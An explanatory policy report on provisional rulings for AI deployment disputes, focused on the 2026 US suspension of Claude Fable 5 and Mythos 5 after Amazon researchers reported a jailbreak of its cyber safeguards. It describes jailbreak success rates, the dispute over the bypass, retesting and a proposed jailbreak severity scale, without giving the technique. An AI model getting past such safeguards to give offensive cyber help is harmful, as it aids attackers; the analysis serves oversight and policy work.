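# Fast provisional rulings on whether an AI model may be deployed

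## Deployment disputes and what a provisional ruling is

A provisional ruling is a decision that the parties must obey at once but that a court or a fuller inquiry can later replace. When a developer, the people who tested its AI model and the government disagree about the model's safety, such a ruling would settle for the time being whether the developer may deploy it. A neutral person or panel would hear and decide the dispute within days or weeks. The developer would then release the model or hold it back while any slower proceedings continued.

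No decision-maker exists to give fast provisional rulings on AI deployment. Building firms in the United Kingdom have had one since 1998 through adjudication, which normally takes 28 days, and safety regulators in other fields give orders that take effect before an investigation is finished. The evidence on whether the method would work for AI therefore comes from these other fields, and it is only as good as the similarity between an AI model and a building contract, a factory or an aircraft.

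### Deployment, safeguards and open weights

Deployment means making a model available to users, who may be the general public, approved customers or the developer's own staff. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (June 2026) that insiders could misuse a model the public never sees, or that it could leak to adversaries. She would rather have someone assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, than treat public release as the main checkpoint.

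Developers can also use staged access, releasing a model to a limited, approved group before any general release. R&D World (2026) dates the current wave of staged releases to April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. OpenAI similarly restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber and, because of biosecurity worries, the life-sciences model GPT-Rosalind. Because staged access is possible, a ruling on a dispute need not simply allow or forbid deployment. Withholding a model also has drawbacks. Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, and those flaws would presumably have stayed open longer under a total ban.

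Safeguards are measures meant to stop a deployed model from giving dangerous help. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests and add automated filters that check its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Developers now stack several safeguards so that the failure of one does less damage, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its November 2025 update cited tests in which sophisticated attackers, given ten attempts, got past the safeguards about half the time.

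A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change the filters, cut off a customer or switch the model off. It can do none of this with copies of an open-weight model that others run. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and the Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer has published the weights, so that companies can run it on their own machines and adapt it. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, warns that nobody can contain a model after this and that others can retrain it to remove the safeguards. Misuse of such models is also harder to prevent and trace, according to the summary of the 2026 edition of Bengio's review by IISD, a sustainable-development institute. Such releases are not rare. Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek all released open-weight models within about three weeks in April 2026,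 according to R&D World.

### Who disagrees, and about what

The developer wants to release the model and usually has its own test results. Evaluators, who may work for an independent firm or a government institute, test the model or its safeguards and report on the risk. Regulators and other officials may have powers to stop a release, or may improvise them. Other companies can also start a dispute. Amazon's warning to US officials, for example, led to the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

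People in the field disagree about which of these should have the last word. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told Axios that the referee must not come from one of the teams, and that authority belongs with government. Patrick Wendell, who co-founded the software company Databricks, wanted a partnership between companies and a regulator. Toner wanted a technically capable agency, backed by outside audits and legal liability. Two more ideas were under discussion by August, and *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes both as potential structures. One was a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before wide release. The other was a standards body, proposed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, that would test models across the industry. Both would produce more evidence about models, but as described there, neither settles what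 happens when a developer disputes that evidence.

Disputes about whether a model is safe to deploy usually mix three questions: what the model can do, whether its safeguards work, and how much of the remaining risk is acceptable. Separating them helps because they need different evidence and arguably different judges.

Capability is the most ordinary of the three to prove. An evaluator sets the model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it, and sees whether it succeeds. A success is hard to dispute, but a failure is weaker evidence because a tester with more skill, more time or better tools might have got the model to succeed. Much of the argument is therefore about how hard the evaluator tried, which an expert with access to the model could probably judge reasonably well in a few weeks.

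The figure of one success in two for ten attempts implies that each attempt has about a 7% chance of getting past the safeguards, if all attempts are independent and equally likely to work. An attacker who made 50 attempts would then get through about 97% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so this estimate is crude, but it shows why "can anyone get past the safeguards?" is a poor question for a decision-maker, since the answer will nearly always be yes. The parties can usefully contest how much skill and effort a jailbreak takes, how dangerous the resulting help is, and whether the same help is available elsewhere. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, made that last point when he told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market".

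Tests cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. Two people may agree that Mythos can write working exploits and on how often its safeguards fail, and still disagree about releasing it, because one gives more weight to the defenders it would help and the other to the attackers. An adjudicator in a building dispute mostly has a contract to apply, but Axios found in June 2026 that the United States had no clear answer to who should decide on intervention over AI models or what evidence should trigger it. A neutral expert could rule quickly on capability and safeguards, but unless somebody else had already set the standard for acceptable risk, the expert would end up setting it alone and in a hurry.

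The decision-maker can make two kinds of error: a false clearance, which lets a developer deploy an unsafe model, and a false hold, which keeps a safe model from its users. Until there is a decision, the model stays available or withheld by default, and the side that the default favours has an incentive to prolong the dispute.

### How a provisional ruling differs from other procedures

A provisional ruling is one that is made on a short deadline, is binding immediately and can be replaced later. Some existing procedures have some of these features, and one has all three, so it is useful to compare how each would handle the same dispute. Suppose that two weeks before a planned release, an evaluator reports that a model's filters fail against a known kind of attack. The developer thinks the test was unrealistic, and the regulator agrees with the evaluator.

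The parties could go to arbitration, provided that they had all agreed to it, which a regulator seldom would. An arbitrator is a neutral private judge and can work faster than a court. But the arbitrator's award is final, and courts will set it aside only on narrow grounds. Since there is normally no second chance, both sides want a full hearing, and that tends to take months at least. (Some arbitration institutions offer emergency arbitrators, who can order temporary measures much sooner. They are a fairly close relative of the provisional decision-maker, though they too depend on the parties' agreement.)

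An outside expert could give an opinion within the fortnight, which is roughly what evaluators do already. But the developer can disagree with the opinion and still release the model on schedule.

Someone with a legal claim could ask a court for a preliminary injunction, an order that holds the parties to a position until trial. It can come quickly and is binding, but the judge typically considers how likely the claimant is to win and what harm each side would suffer in the meantime, and leaves the dispute itself for the trial. A provisional decision-maker would decide the dispute itself, here whether the filters are good enough, on whatever evidence the parties can assemble in the time available. That ruling would not depend on a trial to follow. It would stand until someone obtained a later decision, and indefinitely if no one sought one.

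The regulator might order the developer to wait. An emergency order has all three features, since it is fast, it binds at once, and a court or the regulator can undo it later. An interim measure, which a regulator orders before finishing an investigation, has them too. Neither gives the developer a neutral decision-maker, because in this example the regulator has already taken the evaluator's side and would be ruling on its own disagreement with the developer.

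Where the law requires a licence, by contrast, nobody may deploy a model until a regulator grants permission, and every model goes through the process whether or not anyone objects. A provisional ruling would be made only if someone objected.

A provisional ruling can later be reversed or refused enforcement. A reversal is a later final decision that reaches a different result on the merits, such as that the filters were adequate after all. A refusal of enforcement is a court's decision not to enforce the ruling because the decision-maker lacked authority or acted unfairly, and the court does not judge the filters. A procedure could therefore have few refusals of enforcement and still produce many wrong rulings.

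### How long a model stays current

The argument for a short deadline depends on how soon the next model is released. R&D World reported in June 2026 that the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases (new versions of its most advanced models) was 49 days so far that year, compared with about 170 days in 2023. It attributes both figures to "one tracker" that it does not name, so it is hard to know which releases they cover.

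Other counts are similar. The Chinese financial outlet 财闻, in *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026), relayed a survey by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei of five American and four Chinese developers. Since April 2026 they had averaged 44 days between new high-performance models, a third of the earlier interval. The technology outlet 新智元, in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), put Anthropic's average interval at 46 days in the first half of 2026 and 26 days from July to late September.

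The research group Epoch AI instead measures how long each model stays at the top of an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The next 17 leaders, up to June 2026, led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest of those leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. The match between seven weeks and the unnamed tracker's 49 days looks like a coincidence, because Epoch times the wait until any developer does better, while the tracker times one laboratory's own releases. Epoch also counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. The steps between leaders have become smaller as well as quicker, as The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* points out, so a model can lose first place without losing many customers.

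There is less evidence on customers, but it supports the same conclusion. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* (Cawley, 2026) reported data from Vercel, which hosts web applications. In that data, models had a half-life of six weeks, and most AI traffic went to models less than two months old. Vercel's customers build software and can probably switch models more easily than a hospital or a bank, so six weeks may be near the low end for customers generally.

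In 2023, a 28-day ruling would have taken up about a sixth of the typical gap before the laboratory's next release. With releases 49 days apart, it takes up more than half, and at Anthropic's more recent pace of one every 26 days, the successor would arrive before the ruling. The ruling could still matter after that if, for example, it concerned a set of filters that the successor also uses. A lawsuit that took three years from filing to final appeal would span some 22 releases at the 49-day rate, and the judgment would be of interest mainly as a precedent.

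The number of releases across the industry also matters because it affects workload. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 23 flagship releases from seven laboratories in the first half of 2026, an average of 8 days apart. The same laboratories made 8 releases in 2023, an average of 38 days apart. If somebody disputed each of the 2026 releases, a body working to a 28-day deadline would have three or four cases open at a time. That seems manageable, and most releases would surely go undisputed.

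Toner argued in remarks to Axios that companies have such strong reasons to launch quickly that any pre-release check comes under pressure to finish fast and "could easily turn out to be rushed". The same objection applies to a 28-day ruling, which is rushed by design. The defence is that someone can correct the ruling later, which is at least possible when the model is on the developer's own servers.

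The defence is hardest to sustain for open weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights. The Daiwa Institute of Research reports that some people then expected more competition and innovation, while others worried about safety and national security. On 24 July a group of companies including Microsoft and NVIDIA published a letter urging the US government not to over-regulate open weights. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, 11 days after the announcement. Even if anyone outside China could have bound the company, a 28-day ruling requested on the day of the announcement would have arrived on 13 August, more than two weeks too late to prevent publication.

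## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. It lifted the restrictions 18 days later. A client briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the restrictions the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The department and Anthropic disagreed about whether Fable's safeguards were good enough for public release. They ended the dispute by negotiating, so no neutral party ruled on the question.

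### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was open only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defensive security work, while Fable 5 was open to everyone. Fable 5's most important cyber safeguard was a set of automated filters called classifiers, which Anthropic had set to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin.

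Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that testers, including the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations, spent thousands of hours testing these safeguards before release. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release date several times and nobody had objected.

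Researchers at Amazon tested Fable that week and found a way around some of its safeguards. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly told the company. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government learned of the finding almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about the cyber abilities of other laboratories' models. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

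Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for all users.

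### An export-control letter to one company

Lutnick had used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes that these letters appeal to the government because they take effect immediately and BIS need not publish a draft rule and wait for comments. He notes that BIS had also used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

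Anthropic now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Bloomberg described these terms from a copy of the letter in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, because the rule on "deemed exports" treats a company that gives controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as having exported it to that person's home country. It therefore applied even to a British engineer working for Anthropic in San Francisco on a work visa.

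Americans lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not the user's nationality. Checking was harder for business customers, many of whom connect their own software to Anthropic's models. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that a request may therefore come from a contractor abroad or from an automated system that passes on other people's requests. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build a nationality check and cut off access for everyone.

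The legal basis for this is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. He also cited a statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technology. The main difficulty is that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. Someone who asks Fable a question never sees the model's weights or code, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

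The government could reply that access is equivalent to release, because a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a practice known as distillation. It could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology, such as those that help someone build a cyberweapon. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, but thought it far from clear that remote use of a model is an export. He noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export control, which it would hardly have needed to do if the law already covered it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

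### Notice, reasons, evidence and appeal

The order differed from a provisional ruling in how officials reached it. Anthropic said it had a few hours' notice. In his letter, Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions, and Anthropic wrote that night that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The company had to infer which report had probably prompted the order.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other department had reviewed the decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but the law did not require their approval for an "is informed" letter. When a member asked about Jassy, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that, for the technical side, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),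 the Commerce Department's AI-testing body. His testimony left unclear what CAISI had found before 12 June and whether anyone had consulted it.

As for appeal, Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but the department that had imposed the requirement would also consider the application. On 18 June, two House members from each party sent Lutnick twelve questions. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked among other things what criteria Anthropic would have to meet, how long a decision would take and who in the administration could restore access. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, arguing that access to a model is not an export. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic itself negotiated, and its technical staff were in Washington within two days of the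 order.

There is a respectable case for acting first and explaining later. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026), the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless found the government's position persuasive because, if foreigners might already be using a dangerous capability, the cautious course is to stop the export and argue about the technical merits afterwards. Loveless described the other side's objection as one about threshold and process. Officials may have had a reason to keep details of a working jailbreak out of the letter, which Bloomberg published within four days. But that would not have stopped them from briefing Anthropic properly in private or giving the evidence to someone neutral.

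### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on 13 June, in remarks quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He wrote that a partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted had found a way through the barrier between the consumer model and the full cyber abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order as soon as Anthropic fixed the flaw.

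A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that none of this would have happened if it had paused access. An official who was asked, in effect, why the order covered only one company said no other model reached the bar Mythos had set. The White House may also have had another worry, as the news outlet Semafor reported that it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak.

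Anthropic itself had supplied much of the administration's argument. It had kept Mythos from the public because it considered the model too dangerous, then presented Fable as a version with safeguards that made it fit for general use. An official who believed both statements would be alarmed by any flaw in the safeguards. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), remarked that if a company describes its product "as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe it.

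Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed nothing new. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. The company also argued that no developer can make a model immune to jailbreaks. If one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, it wrote, the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. But it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay days earlier.

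These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both sides agree that Amazon found something and that Anthropic left the model running. Sacks describes this as refusing to fix a flaw, but nobody can train and test a new filter in 90 minutes, and Anthropic's eventual filter took about two weeks. Anthropic's choice on Friday afternoon was whether to take Fable down. It had somewhat longer than 90 minutes to consider this, because Amazon had already been in touch. It evidently thought the finding too minor to justify a pause, and whether it was right depends on what was in Amazon's report.

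Very few outsiders had read that report, and Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, believed she was the only one. She thought that the model had done ordinary defensive work, that this was not a bypass, and that the order was hasty and misguided. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that developers could not remove the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She is well qualified to judge, having helped renegotiate the international export rules on hacking software, but Anthropic chose her and gave her the report.

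Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, had seen an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk in it that other public models did not also present, and he said almost nobody in the security industry saw a factual basis for the order (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter calling on the government to "Free Fable" (CyberScoop, *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). Moussouris said the signatories she knew had not read the report, so the letter is weak evidence about what Amazon found. It is better evidence about what other models can do, because the signatories use those models every day.

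AI Village, which runs events where hackers attack AI models, helped write the open letter. It agreed with Lutnick that determined attackers can get past guardrails, but said this is true of all language models. AI Village wrote in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that a standard of perfect resistance "would be impossible to apply consistently".

Some people suspected that the order was a punishment. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Sacks denied that the order had any connection to the dispute.

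The officials' distrust also has a more ordinary explanation. They had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told them that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan relay Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. If so, the Amazon report may have mainly given officials an occasion to act on concerns they already had.

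### The return of the models

The talks had reached an impasse by 16 June. Lutnick made the first concession on 26 June, the day OpenAI said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. He dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

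Fable 5 stayed off even though it had more safeguards. Anybody could sign up for it, whereas officials could check a list of organisations one by one. The government had in effect replaced a ban with staged access. This also solved the nationality problem, since Anthropic now only had to know which organisation a user belonged to.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide on 1 July. In return, the company agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to new models and a share of its computing power.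 These terms cover much more than the one jailbreak, and they do not settle whether it had justified the order.

Fable was unavailable for about 18 days, more than a third of the 49-day median gap between a leading laboratory's releases at the time. The order had lasting value for the government. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to use if they stayed out of the voluntary testing scheme that Trump had set up by executive order on 2 June. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but said the episode showed the dangers of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

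### What the later tests found

During the suspension, Anthropic gave other models the tasks in the Amazon report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities Fable had found. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight models Anthropic tried could do this too: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7. Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap model, so the exploit cannot have been very demanding to write.

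These results are strong evidence that the report revealed no ability that attackers lacked, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked. According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers had worked with flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. Such a test can show that a model does something its filters should have stopped. Testing whether the technique would also bring out the abilities that set Mythos apart would require trying it on difficult flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no such abilities, but its account did not include a test of this sort.

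The exploit code also seems inconsistent with Anthropic's claim that the behaviour was a "borderline case" involving only routine defensive work. Anthropic's longer description of Fable's filters, published after the relaunch, lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that the filters should block. The administration was arguably right that a safeguard had failed, even if the failure did little harm.

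Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, and it now does so in more than 99% of cases. The company said the answers in the remaining cases may lack the detail an attacker would need. The 99% figure applies only to this technique, and a determined attacker would presumably look for another.

The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but didn't say how many more. That is a serious omission, because programmers with innocent requests must vastly outnumber attackers using this method, so even a small rise in wrongly blocked requests would affect far more programmers than attackers. Moussouris had predicted that a fix would make the model worse for defenders, and as far as anyone can tell without the number, she was right. In July she was still complaining about "trigger-happy guardrails".

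CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and according to Anthropic's announcement, its researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The announcement contains no figures from CAISI's tests, and Anthropic needed good relations with the government at the time. If Anthropic's account is accurate, it weakens the case for the original order, because CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS and its verdict covered the safeguards that Fable had on 12 June.

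On 29 July, FAR.AI released a more independent comparison, which tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate what an attacker would have to spend on a reliable jailbreak. It found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, and Grok's weakest area for $24, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI tested Fable after Anthropic had improved the filters, so the result does not directly show how strong they were in June. But it suggests that a government targeting the weakest safeguards first would have started with other companies.

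### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Much of the June argument was about whether the jailbreak was serious, and the two sides had no common way to measure that. When Fable returned, Anthropic proposed one, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Assessors would score a jailbreak on four points:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that attackers already have.
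- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

In the draft, assessors add up the scores to get a level on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and record CJS-0, however broad or easy the jailbreak is.

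Capability gain therefore matters most, and it depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrated this with Log4Shell, a widespread software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have scored high, but one that finds it today would score zero because every scanner can detect it. By the same reasoning, the Amazon finding would probably be a CJS-0, because eight other models could reproduce the exploit.

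Anthropic's main defence in June is built into the scale it later proposed. An attacker does gain little from a jailbreak that offers nothing new, so this does not make the scale wrong. But a jailbreak is rated less severe whenever a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, and a careless developer could point to an even more careless one. A government also cannot tell from the scale at which level it should order a model withdrawn. For the most severe class, Anthropic committed only to starting work on countermeasures immediately.

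In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, also proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System for software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria are close to Anthropic's. The proposal came from the companies whose models the system would grade.

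### Which questions a neutral person could have answered

A neutral decision-maker with technical help, access to the models and a copy of the Amazon report could have answered several factual questions in June:

- Did the technique get past a safeguard that should have stopped it? The decision-maker would compare the report with Anthropic's own list of what the filters should block.
- Could other available models produce the same results? Anthropic had a partial answer on the day of the order, and an independent tester could have checked it within days.
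- Would the technique also work on difficult flaws that weaker models miss? A tester could have run it on Fable and compared the results with those of Mythos 5.
- How long would a better filter take, and how many legitimate requests would it block? Anthropic could have given an estimate at the start and measured the result later.
- What did officials ask Anthropic to do on 12 June, how much did they tell it, and what did it reply? Call records and messages would settle most of this.
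- Had a China-linked group gained access to Mythos? The evidence may well be secret, so the decision-maker would have needed a security clearance.

Whether remote access to a model counts as an export is a question of law, and a technical expert would be the wrong person to decide it. The remaining disagreements were about policy:

- Should a model come off the market for giving help that attackers can already get elsewhere?
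- How many defenders' requests is it worth blocking to stop one attacker?
- Should a model stay available while its developer repairs a safeguard?
- Should users in allied countries lose access because of a worry about China?
- Must the government treat every developer's models alike, or may it start with the most capable one?

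## United States: pre-release review, court injunctions and proposed powers to block

The US government adopted a procedure for examining unreleased models ten days before it suspended Fable 5. Developers take part voluntarily, and the published rules include no way for them to dispute officials' conclusions. Developers who object can go to court, as Anthropic did in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, and won a preliminary injunction in 17 days. In June 2026, Anthropic published options for a legal power to block dangerous models.

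### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified process that measures their cyber abilities. A biology model such as GPT-Rosalind would therefore fall outside the definition unless it was also good at hacking.

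A developer that takes part can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom officials help to choose. General release may come later still, after this staged access. Thirty days is about 60% of the 49-day median gap between releases. The order sets no deadline for officials to reach a conclusion, because it formally gives them no decision to make.

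Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite the order as authority to require a licence, but the order does not ban licensing. Another clause preserves whatever powers they have under other laws, including the export controls that stopped Fable.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but still had not published it on 13 October. That day, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tested Fable before release.

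Developers have no known way to contest a decision. The order has no procedure for disputing whether a model is covered, and it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer could still sue under another law. The framework may contain an appeal process, but its text is not public.

### The release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through an early version of this review in June, before the framework existed. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, but it showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities, and at their request it began with a small group of partners on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, 12 days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

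It is unclear how much say the government had in choosing the customers. The headline of O'Brien's report called them "Trump-approved", but OpenAI's announcement, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, said only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". OpenAI could have told officials who the customers were without needing the officials' approval, but it may have seen little difference between the two so soon after Anthropic lost two models.

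Critics on both the left and right think the scheme is voluntary in name only. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls it de facto licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same view on the day of the limited launch, citing Fable and GPT-5.6. The critics are probably right about the pressure on developers. But the informal system protects developers less than licensing would in one respect. A licensing system would normally have published criteria and a formal refusal that a court could review, whereas OpenAI had agreed to a request and so had no order to challenge.

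### Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon

Anthropic's suit concerned what the military could use Claude for and whether the government could blacklist a supplier that refused its terms, not whether a model was safe to release. The case still shows how quickly American courts can act when the government moves against an AI developer, and what they will and will not decide.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused on 26 February, keeping its bans on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The next day, shortly before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two procurement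 laws.

Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sole authority to review designations under one of those laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on the same day.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Case filed | 9 March | 9 March |
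| Interim ruling | 26 March: injunction granted | 8 April: stay refused |
| Days from filing to interim ruling | 17 | 30 |
| Judgment | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Days from filing to judgment | 171 | 200 |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled two days after a 90-minute hearing. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) barred agencies from enforcing Trump's directive and barred the Pentagon from enforcing the contractor ban or the Section 3252 designation. Lin delayed the order's effect for seven days and required Anthropic to post a bond of only $100.

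Lin wrote in her opinion, quoted by Breaking Defense, that the evidence "strongly suggests" the official reasons were a pretext for "unlawful retaliation". The Associated Press' *U.S. judge blocks Pentagon’s ‘Orwellian notion’* (2026) reports that she said she was not ruling on the policy debate about how the military may use Claude. The Pentagon did not have to keep using Claude and could switch to another supplier by lawful means.

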